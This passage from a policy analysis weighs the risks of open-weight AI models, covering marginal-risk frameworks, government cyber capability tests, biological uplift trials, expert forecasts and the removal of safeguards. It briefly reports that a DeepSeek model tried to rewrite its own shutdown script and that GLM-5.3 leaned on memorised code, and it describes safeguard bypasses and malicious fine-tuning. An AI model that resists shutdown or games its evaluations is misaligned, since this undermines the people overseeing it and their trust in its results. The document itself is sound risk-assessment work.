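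Both groups have resisted the broad antitrust exemption that large AI companies want for a coordinated slowdown. Hanley and Rao call the request a ruse, and Daniel Hanley also co-wrote the joint report with Mozilla. The Trump administration called it "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Narrower cooperation may have better prospects. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that a senior American official said enforcers need to hear more about proposed safety collaborations before judging them.

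## The case for judging each release by its added risk

Publishing a model's weights may add almost nothing to the danger of an attack or may add a great deal, depending on the model, so some researchers reject the idea that openness is safe or unsafe in general. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) offers a procedure for telling these cases apart. Several of its 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face, but the procedure does not always favour openness.

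### The six steps

The procedure adapts threat modelling, which computer-security specialists use to work out who might attack a system and how. For each kind of misuse, an analyst should:

1. Name the threat, including who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would use the model.
2. Describe the existing risk, meaning how much of this harm happens or could happen without open models.
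3. Describe the existing defences, both technical and legal.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk, by comparing the open model with web search, older software or a closed model whose safeguards sometimes fail.
5. Judge how easily defenders could respond to any new risk, perhaps with the help of AI.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how fast models will improve.

Kapoor and colleagues found considerable added risk from open image generators, which people had used to make sexual images of real individuals without their consent. They also checked seven earlier studies of different kinds of misuse and judged six incomplete. One of the six was the 2023 paper by Seger and colleagues, a main source of the case for limiting access. Its discussion of malware did not establish how common malware attacks already were or compare open models with closed ones. Kapoor and colleagues stress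 that an incomplete study may still be right, but it cannot show on its own that open models add risk.

### A cyber case and a biological case

For cybersecurity, Kapoor and colleagues examined the use of AI to find weaknesses in software. Attackers range from lone hackers to states. They already have free automated tools and an advantage over defenders, since they need only one weakness while defenders must deal with all of them. Defenders use similar tools, pay outsiders to report flaws, and layer their protections so that one failure does not expose everything.

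The team knew of no case in which criminals had succeeded in automating this work with an open model. It was also unclear whether closed models would stop them, because a request to find flaws in a piece of code looks the same whether it comes from an attacker or the code's owner. In one demonstration, ChatGPT and the open model Llama 2 both spotted the same flaw. Defenders could use the new tools too, and had better access to their own systems than attackers did. The team therefore rated the added risk as low.

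That verdict dates from February 2024 and assumes that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Both assumptions are much less secure now that AI agents can find previously unknown flaws and Kimi K3 has brought open weights close to the frontier. An analyst would have to repeat at least the last three steps before using the 2024 result to justify a release today.

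Kapoor and colleagues examined a 2023 study by Gopal and colleagues on whether open weights would give many people access to pandemic viruses. The study clearly defined the threat as untrained people obtaining and building a dangerous virus, but it did not estimate how likely such an attack was without AI. It discussed some obstacles, such as the small number of people able to assemble an influenza virus, but left out controls on raw materials and on the machines that make DNA. It also did not compare the model's answers with web search results. By early 2024, two other studies had found that language models did not significantly improve access to the relevant information. Gopal and colleagues proposed legal liability and insurance as defences, without evidence that either would work.

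The risk is therefore unproven, which does not mean it is low. Righetti later estimated a 0.15% yearly chance of an engineered epidemic, which fills part of the gap in the second step, though the estimate has a wide range. The fourth step needs new tests whenever models improve.

The framework leaves open who should bear the burden of proof. Kapoor and colleagues want policymakers to consider further measures once research has shown a significant added risk. For pandemics, that proof may come too late, which is also the problem with the industry letter's demand for demonstrated harm. Supporters of limits would make the developer show that a release is safe, and developers could use the same six steps to do so. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their framework does not weigh benefits against risks and cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of, so it cannot settle a release decision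 alone.

### Turning assessments into release rules

Özcan and colleagues suggest a system of tiers based on this kind of assessment. Most models would remain open to everyone. If a frontier model exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value, only verified researchers could download it, much as medical databases such as UK Biobank restrict access to patient data. Other researchers could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them its weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any of these tiers.

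Government AI safety institutes would help set the thresholds, because developers now apply different ones. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its Claude Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published model weights with few constraints, and that model scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. The comparison shows that one company's caution may achieve little without a common standard, though it does not prove that DeepSeek's model was dangerous, because general benchmarks do not measure skill with weapons. The tiers also depend on developers keeping restricted weights secure, as the leak of Meta's first LLaMA model showed.

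*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), published by the Chinese developer Z.AI and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, sets out a more detailed scheme. It matches scrutiny to how a model compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them needs the most intensive testing and an outside audit, one at the same level needs standardised tests, and one far behind needs only simple checks. Under the framework, developers should test what a well-equipped attacker could make the model do after training it further, rather than how it behaves as released.

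Depending on the results, a model falls into a green zone (full release), a yellow zone (restricted or staged release) or a red zone (suspension). Z.AI staged its release of GLM-5.3. It first had vetted security partners test the model, then widened access through an API, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

Notably, a company that publishes frontier weights helped write the scheme, under which some models should stay closed. But the scheme is voluntary, and Z.AI would judge its own products. Like Amodei's proposal, it applies lighter checks to models that have fallen behind the frontier, even if they remain dangerous. Fixed red lines for biological and cyber capabilities could prevent this if developers test every model against them.

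### Resilience instead of non-proliferation

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who worked on the 2024 framework, go further in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through society over decades, as electricity did, and to remain under human control. On that view, governments should focus mainly on resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, rather than on keeping models from spreading.

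Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that non-proliferation can work, because the knowledge needed to build strong models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling. Like the industry letter, they warn that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They place little trust in a model's refusals, since a model asked to write a persuasive email cannot distinguish a marketer from a fraudster. Email filters and other defences at the point of attack have more information to use.

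As part of this programme, Narayanan and Kapoor support disclosure requirements, incident reporting and whistleblower protection because these reduce uncertainty about the risks. They also favour competition, including through open releases, because it avoids dependence on one supplier. They concede that if their forecast is wrong and a superintelligent AI appears, promoting competition and open models could make it harder to control.

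Their argument is more convincing for cyber attacks than for biological ones. A software company can release a fix within days, but Amodei fears that defence against a biological attack would take years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists measures that would still help, such as screening DNA orders, detecting outbreaks early and stockpiling medical supplies. It also notes that there is little concrete evidence of how well most resilience measures work against AI-related harms, and that organisations tend to underinvest in them because the benefits go mostly to others.

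Resilience is compatible with limits on access. Many supporters of limits want them in order to give governments more time to build these defences. Tse and colleagues combine the two ideas in a release threshold that rises or falls with how much harm a society can absorb. However, weights cross borders easily, so a developer would have to consider the least prepared countries as well as its own.

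### When small increases add up

Judging each release separately can miss growth in the total risk. Bengio and colleagues warn in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that small increases can compound into a large one even when each looks acceptable. Suppose that each of ten releases adds 5% to the risk that exists when it appears. Every developer could truthfully report an increase of only 5%, but the risk after all ten would be about 63% above its starting level (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63). A fifteenth such release would take it past double.

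How much a 63% rise matters depends on the starting level. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating added risk in absolute terms. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would mean far more extra deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The ten releases would raise the yearly chance of an engineered epidemic from Righetti's 0.15% to about 0.24%. The increase is less than a tenth of a percentage point, but it would add many expected deaths if such an epidemic would kill millions.

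Steps this small would also be impossible to measure, because the uncertainty around Righetti's starting figure is far larger than 5%. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends that developers identify, at a minimum, "substantial" increases, which it defines as more than detectable, so all ten releases would pass. The example assumes that every release adds risk, but a model that merely duplicates an existing one may add almost none, and better defences could lower the total risk between releases.

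A release's added risk depends on the baseline, the situation with which the developer compares its model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, criticise OpenAI for clearing its open-weight gpt-oss by comparison with existing models, which they call "a moving target". Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, referred to this kind of comparison in their safety frameworks. A company could use such a comparison to justify weakening its safeguards after a rival releases a similar model with weaker ones. OpenAI promises to announce any such change and to stay more protective than the rival, but the least careful company would still influence everyone else's standard.

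The comparison is also less reliable than it looks. Williams and colleagues point out that a second unguarded model leaves the risk of misuse unchanged only if attackers know about the first, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both. An attacker used to a closed chatbot may lack the hardware to run a large open model, and two models with different strengths may help more than either alone. Williams and colleagues compare the situation to a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have developed cancer anyway, yet courts in some countries would hold all five owners liable.

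One remedy is to measure added risk against a fixed baseline, such as the technology available in 2023. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers state whether their baseline includes existing AI models, and prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable. A fixed baseline reveals the 63%, but it also counts risk from earlier releases against a new model, even though blocking that model would not remove the risk.

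A cumulative limit goes further by capping the total. If the cap were 20% above the starting level, the first three releases in the example would pass, with a total rise of about 16%, and the fourth would fail at about 22%. The first developers to release would use up the allowance, and enforcing the limit would require an authority with power over all developers, including foreign ones. Tse and colleagues propose a milder step, periodically reviewing whether the trend across releases calls for a stricter threshold. Outsiders also could not yet check compliance with a cap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every company below 25% on defining acceptable risk in terms that others can verify.

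Governments need both comparisons. They can use the added risk over existing models to judge whether stopping one release would do any good, and the total added risk since a fixed date to judge whether defences or the rules for everyone need strengthening.

### How the positions compare

The table shows what each group expects the three policies to do to the risk of catastrophic misuse.

| Position | Publishing the strongest weights | Mandatory disclosure | Antitrust action |
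|---|---|---|---|
| Limit access (Amodei, Hendrycks and colleagues) | Harm above a danger threshold, because nobody can monitor or recall the model | Help, if sensitive details go only to government | Harm where it deters cooperation; Anthropic wants a safe harbour for sharing warnings |
| Wide access with strong rules (Mozilla, Open Markets Institute) | Help, because outsiders can test models and fewer services depend on one supplier | Help, because overseers can check companies' claims | Help, because it reduces the power of a few companies |
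| Wide access with few rules (Andreessen Horowitz, Sacks, Baasch) | Help, because defenders get strong tools and American developers keep their lead | Harm if heavy duties slow American developers | Little help, because Baasch sees enough competition already |
| Judge the added risk (Kapoor and colleagues, Özcan and colleagues, Tse and colleagues) | Depends on the threat, the baseline and the defences | Help, because risk estimates need test results, though duties should not overburden open developers | Uncertain; Kapoor and colleagues want regulators to measure the benefits of openness first |
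| Build resilience (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Mostly help, because it spreads defensive tools and avoids dependence on one model | Help, because it reduces uncertainty | Help where it preserves competition |

Several disagreements about facts lie behind these differences:

- How much does an open model add to what an attacker can already do, and at which stage of an attack?
- Can any safeguard survive once the weights are public?
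- Do defenders benefit from wide access as quickly as attackers do?
- Do disclosure laws give overseers information they can act on, and do the published details help rivals or attackers?
- Does competition lead companies to weaken safeguards, and does antitrust law prevent them from cooperating on safety?
- Could the few companies or governments that control the strongest models cause mass harm themselves?

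## What open-weight models add to an attacker's means

An open-weight model adds to an attacker's means only what the attacker could not already get from closed models, older open models or the internet. Researchers have measured this best for cyber attacks, because a computer can check whether an attack on a test network worked. The evidence on biological attacks comes from knowledge tests, expert forecasts and a few trials with volunteers.

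### How far open models trail in hacking

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in cyber capability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two open models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and V4-Pro from DeepSeek. For each, AISI looked for a closed model with similar results and counted the months between the two releases.

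The first set of tests had 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or working out what a piece of compiled software does. Eighteen needed only a technical background, while eight would typically need a specialist with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

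The second set used simulated company networks, in which a model has to plan and carry out a long attack by itself. The network AISI describes in most detail, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the strongest models for hacking even when new.

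AISI concluded that leading open models trailed by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. The 7-month figure is less reliable because it rests on only a few simulated networks. AISI also could not tell whether models got stuck because they lacked hacking skill or because they could not manage a long plan. The difference matters because an attacker with some experience could take over the planning but might be unable to supply the missing skill.

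The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, obtained similar results. It rated GLM-5.2 as similar in cyber capability to Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and similar in overall capability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older (CAISI, 2026).

Open models were also much cheaper to use. At advertised prices, one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times as much as DeepSeek V4-Pro at $0.28. A state would hardly notice the saving, but a small criminal group could use it to attack more targets or to attack the same one repeatedly. AISI compared each open model only with the closed model it matched, so the price gap might be narrower with a smaller closed model.

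### The joint test of Kimi K3

AISI's estimate did not cover Kimi K3, which Moonshot had just unveiled. On 23 July AISI and CAISI published joint results for K3, which NIST updated in August. K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2 but clearly worse than the best American models.

On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven.

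The other test was ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The model is given each flaw and has to turn it into an exploit, a working method of attack. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, in which the attacker can run any program on the victim's machine. K3 achieved this on none of the flaws, while the best closed models averaged 20. K3 did make partial progress, and scored 32% overall, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2.

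The gap between 0 and 20 is too large to be due to chance. The single full solve is harder to interpret, because one success in ten is compatible with a true success rate from below 1% to about 45%. The testers could run only a few of their usual evaluations on K3, and their estimate of its overall cyber capability comes from ExploitBench alone.

They switched off the outer safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability. Ordinary customers get the guarded versions, whereas K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or network attacks. K3's value to an attacker depends on how it compares with the help that guarded closed models still give. A model can therefore be much less capable than the leading models and still be the best hacking tool available to some attackers.

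### GLM-5.3 and the arrival of exploit building

Z.ai unveiled GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back its weights for two weeks because of its hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In the company's own tests, it scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, against 78.0% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, a closed model available only to vetted organisations. Z.ai also timed both models on a set of attack-development tasks. The reporters Baptista and Chen write that GLM-5.3 had finished 105 tasks after two hours, against 181 for Mythos 5, and 130 after six hours, against 247. In those four extra hours, GLM-5.3 finished another 25 tasks and Mythos 5 another 66, which suggests that the open model was further behind on the harder tasks.

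Comparing GLM-5.3 with an older model, Claude Mythos Preview, is more informative about the preparation window. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected defenders because it could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without human help. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and modify them. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model had strong abilities of the same kind. Anthropic found that it came close to Mythos Preview in exploit tests, according to Abdullahi (2026) in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*. AISI had cautioned in July that it could not predict from its estimate whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview represented. GLM-5.3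 nearly did so in exploit building within about five months of Mythos Preview.

Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but testers without that commercial interest also found a large advance. In September, CAISI rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

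The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios drawn from real incidents. The model had to choose a route through a simulated network, coordinate steps that depended on one another and recover from failures. It refused none of the tasks and completed three of the scenarios at least once each, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. According to Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), Irregular had seen a similar progression in closed models beginning with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) notes that GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models.

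The table brings together the comparisons that allow a rough count in months.

| What the testers compared | Open-weight model | Closed model with similar results | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5 months |
| Attacks on simulated networks (AISI) | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Almost 7 months |
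| Overall capability (CAISI) | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |
| Building exploits (Fasano and colleagues) | GLM-5.3, weights in late August 2026 | Mythos Preview, April 2026 (slightly stronger) | About 5 months |

These gaps are measured from one announcement or release to another. Developers have a model in-house before they announce it, so a capability may exist for longer than the table shows before a downloadable model has it. That extra time helps defenders only if the developer tells them about the capability or lets them use it.

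### Why a high score does not mean a successful attack

Both main tests give the model a head start. ExploitBench supplies the flaw, and The Last Ones begins after the attacker has gained access to the network. The designers also made sure that a route to the target exists. A real attacker would have to find a way in and might then find no route to anything valuable. Criminals can often get initial access by phishing, though, so leaving that step out of the test is a smaller gap than it may seem.

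A more serious limitation is that the simulated networks have no security staff or defensive software, and the test doesn't penalize a model for setting off an alarm. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success, an attacker who could try ten times without consequences would succeed about 65% of the time. If each failure also carried a 50% chance that defenders would notice and shut the attacker out for good, the chance of success would fall to about 18%, even if the attacker planned more attempts. The 50% is invented, but it shows how much a result can depend on something the test leaves out. NIST therefore limits its conclusion to small, weakly defended company systems that an attacker has already entered.

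Remembering code from training can also inflate a model's scores. In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. The model had probably seen the original programs during training, so it could compare the altered code with what it remembered. Remembered code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular's reviewers examined, though in some of those runs the model had already found the flaw by other means. This comparison would be much less useful for finding a flaw that was already in the original program. Pogorelec reports that Irregular had observed the same behaviour in closed models, so it is a reason to doubt absolute scores more than the gap between open and closed models.

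Other features of the tests make the models look weaker than they are. AISI did not adjust its set-up to improve the open models' performance, and it limited how much text each one could process. An attacker could train a model further, connect it to better tools or step in whenever it got stuck. A downloaded model also remains available as people invent better ways of using it, so it may later do more than it could in tests at the time of release.

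The meaning of a score also depends on who the attacker is. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes that before testing, testers describe the assumed attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and available time. A model that finishes half of a long attack might be useless to a beginner, who could not do the rest, but might save a professional team days of work. If two laboratories don't state which attacker they assume, they can report the same score for different risks.

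Even a good test may fail to show that a model is safe. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". In February 2026, after extensive testing of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that the model would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

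Breaking into a company rarely causes a catastrophe. A cyber attack would usually kill people only if it disrupted a hospital, a power grid or a similar system for long enough for its backups to fail. None of the published results for GLM-5.2, K3 or GLM-5.3 shows a model doing this. A billion dollars of damage is easier to imagine, because attackers could repeat a cheap attack across thousands of weakly defended organisations. The cyber tests are therefore better evidence of a growing economic risk than of a growing risk of mass deaths.

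### What open models know about biological weapons

In August 2025 OpenAI published an unusually demanding test of its open-weight model, gpt-oss. Using a method they call malicious fine-tuning, its researchers trained the model to be as dangerous as possible, as a capable attacker might. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating a threat while it could browse the web. For cyber attacks, they trained it to solve hacking puzzles.

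The modified gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" danger level in both fields. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities available from other open models but did not advance them substantially. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

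The method remains useful, and Tse and colleagues ask developers for tests of this kind in their framework. But the result is out of date, because it compares gpt-oss with the models of mid-2025 and much stronger open models have appeared since then. People can also disagree about what counts as a small addition. Zhang reports that on one test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, the larger gpt-oss model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed model. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 did about as well, and the best models came within five points of the estimated score of human experts. By that measure, open models had almost caught up by August 2025, though the similar scores may only mean that the test had become too easy to separate strong models.

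Moonshot published Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 without a safety evaluation of its own, so outside researchers did one. *An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5* reports that the model's dual-use capabilities (those with both beneficial and harmful applications) were similar to those of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, closed models only one to two months older. K2.5 refused far fewer requests related to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. In hacking, it was competitive but fell short of the best closed models at finding and exploiting flaws on its own. Open models thus appear to trail closed ones by less time in weapons-related knowledge than in long cyber attacks, although the two estimates come from different tests.

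These tests measure whether a model can answer difficult questions. An attacker also has to recognise a wrong answer, obtain materials and carry out delicate work by hand. Only trials with people can show how much a model helps with those tasks.

### Trials of novices with and without AI

In an uplift trial, researchers give similar people the same task and let only some of them use an AI model. For safety, the researchers substitute harmless work for dangerous work or ask for written plans that nobody carries out.

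The first large trials found little benefit from using a language model. In 2024, the research organisation RAND had teams plan a hypothetical biological attack and found no statistically significant difference between plans made with a language model and those made with the internet alone. The same year, OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Those who used GPT-4 gave slightly more accurate and complete answers, but these differences were not statistically significant either.

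By 2025 the results for written work had changed. Anthropic asked small groups of volunteers to draft plans for acquiring biological weapons, and those using Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reported a larger trial on biology problems solvable at a computer. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices without it, and on several of the tests they did better than experts with only the internet.

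A laboratory trial produced a different result. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to two groups and had them attempt harmless tasks that together resembled the work needed to produce a virus. About half could use AI models, and the others had the internet. Only about four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core sequence of tasks.

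*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* had too few successes to detect a moderate effect on the whole sequence. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers' best combined estimate was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. These results are evidence against a large effect on laboratory skill but are compatible with a modest one.

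A modest effect can compound because an attacker has to get through several stages. If AI made each of five stages 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the chance of completing all five would be about 5.4 times as high (1.4^5). This assumes that the stages are independent and that the best estimate is correct for each one, and the trial supports neither assumption well. Still, the calculation explains why the trial's result has not reassured everyone, even though it looks like a failure at the level of single tasks.

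The volunteers used models from 2025. CAISI's comparison suggests that GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, had overtaken those models in overall capability by June 2026. Newer models may also give better practical help, for example by commenting on photographs of an experiment, but nobody can infer the size of any such improvement from the 2025 trial. The trials also measured novices, while people who already have some training are probably the most likely to turn better information into a weapon.

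### Expert forecasts of an AI-enabled epidemic

Since nobody can run an experiment on real attacks, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 forecasters with strong track records. Its 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, reports their estimates of the yearly chance that people will cause, deliberately or by accident, an epidemic that kills more than 100,000. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI models could match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

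The institute then asked for estimates with two protections in place: companies that sell synthetic DNA would have to screen orders and customers, and AI developers would keep their models closed and protect them against attempts to get round their safeguards. The median estimate fell to 0.4%, close to the initial estimate.

| Situation | Median expert estimate of the yearly chance |
|---|---|
| Experts' starting estimate | 0.3% |
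| AI matches top virologists on the troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| The same, with DNA screening and well-protected closed models | 0.4% |

The fivefold rise is similar to the roughly sixfold rise Righetti and his reviewers estimated for a somewhat different scenario. Both estimates rely on judgement, and experts in this small field read one another's work, so the agreement is weaker evidence than two independent measurements would be. The institute's experts also underestimated how fast AI was improving. Most expected models to reach the virologists' level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already reached it when the institute had it tested in 2025.

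The fall from 1.5% to 0.4%, which supporters of closed models can cite, doesn't show how much closing the weights would achieve by itself, since DNA screening might account for most of the reduction. The protection from closed weights is also no longer fully available, because capable open models already exist and would stay in circulation even if future ones were closed. DNA screening would work against an attacker with either an open or a closed model.

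### What attackers already get from closed models

On 18 November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators asked. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) reports that the plans included mass-casualty bombings in American cities and attacks on the electrical grid. Open weights add less to this sort of planning than their critics often assume, though they do remove the risk that the developer will notice.

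Real terrorists use AI as well. In 2025 and 2026, Juelich interviewed former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria. They said the group had begun using AI years earlier, and Juelich describes its use in both combat and daily operations. The interviews are evidence that at least some terrorist groups are interested in AI, but former members' accounts are hard to check and cannot show whether attacks would have failed without it.

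The main public record for biology is Anthropic's threat report of September 2026. Anthropic described several cases in which researchers tried to use its models for work that could have harmful applications, and wrote that it had disrupted the activity each time. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, the biosecurity specialist David Stiefel takes the report as clear evidence that some people will try to misuse AI, but the biological cases are more ambiguous. Anthropic acknowledges that beneficial and harmful research are often difficult to tell apart, so some of those users may have had legitimate aims.

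The record also contains only the attempts Anthropic noticed, and nobody knows how many it missed. Nobody compiles such a record for open models, because people can run them on their own machines. A small number of known cases involving open weights is therefore weak evidence that such misuse is rare.

Closed models seem to refuse some kinds of tasks much more often than others. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in most trials but failed against the guarded Claude models. If that result is typical, open weights help attackers most with the tasks that closed developers guard against best, currently advanced hacking and detailed biological work. Attackers can get help with general planning, propaganda and everyday fraud from either open or closed models.

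Attackers may also have little use for the most advanced help. The Combating Terrorism Center article *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* argues that terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* describes the expected effect of AI as "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses.

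History is a good guide to what most groups will do, but it is less useful for predicting catastrophic misuse, because one exception would be enough. Open models are also becoming cheap, accessible and easy to adapt, so groups that have historically preferred tools with these qualities may eventually turn to them. Their clearest weakness is reliability. K3, for example, succeeded in only one of ten attempts.

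### What would count as evidence

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center on 15 October 2026, examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. The study, by four authors including Juelich, ends with nine falsifiable predictions and two hypothetical scenarios.

The study defines a major attack using much the same thresholds for casualties and damage as California's SB 53. Its lead author, the computer scientist Stephen Casper, said in an interview with Pazzanese (2026), *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, that the attackers will probably have used either a poorly safeguarded closed model or an open-weight one.

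An attack with a well-guarded closed model would count against Casper's prediction. It would suggest that even good safeguards fail against determined people, which would weaken the case for keeping models closed. The two outcomes that would fit the prediction have different implications for policy. If the attackers used a badly guarded closed model, restricting open weights would not have stopped them, but better safeguards might have. If they used an open model, investigators would need to find out whether a closed model had refused to help and whether an older open model would have been good enough.

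Investigators would also have to establish that the AI made a difference. Finding a model on an attacker's computer proves only that the attacker had it. Stronger evidence would be a record showing that the attacker failed repeatedly before using the model and succeeded afterwards, or a correct solution to a technical problem that the attacker could not have solved otherwise. The developer's logs could supply such a record if the model was closed, but with an open model investigators would depend on files that the attacker had failed to delete.

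Governments can learn more without waiting for a disaster. If criminals move to an open model after a closed developer bans them, that would show that open weights undermine safeguards in practice. Police could look for this in ordinary hacking cases, which are far more common than terrorism. For biology, researchers could repeat the laboratory trial with a current open model and participants who already have some training, which would test the least understood link in the chain. If these participants still did no better than a group with only the internet, the forecasts of a fivefold rise would be hard to defend.

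## What can limit the harm once weights are public

Monitoring, filters and account bans depend on requests passing through the developer's servers, so none of them works when someone runs a downloaded copy elsewhere.

The developer also loses the power to correct a mistake. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

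A recent test by Concordia AI suggests that a provider's guardrails can greatly reduce unsafe behavior. According to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with filters active. The test concerned loss of control rather than misuse, but anyone who downloads a model can run it without those guardrails.

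Safeguards built into a model remain after it is downloaded, although further training can remove trained refusals. Casper and colleagues expect that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any built-in safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make removing them slow and expensive.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A model that refuses to discuss a subject still contains information about it. Removing the subject from the training data is more durable, because the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network, mostly weights). They trained the models on about 550 billion tokens (words and word fragments).

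The team first searched the training documents for technical terms linked to biological threats. More than 90% of documents contained too few to need further review. In one version of the filter, a small classifier then examined some of the flagged documents and put back the harmless ones. The strictest version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

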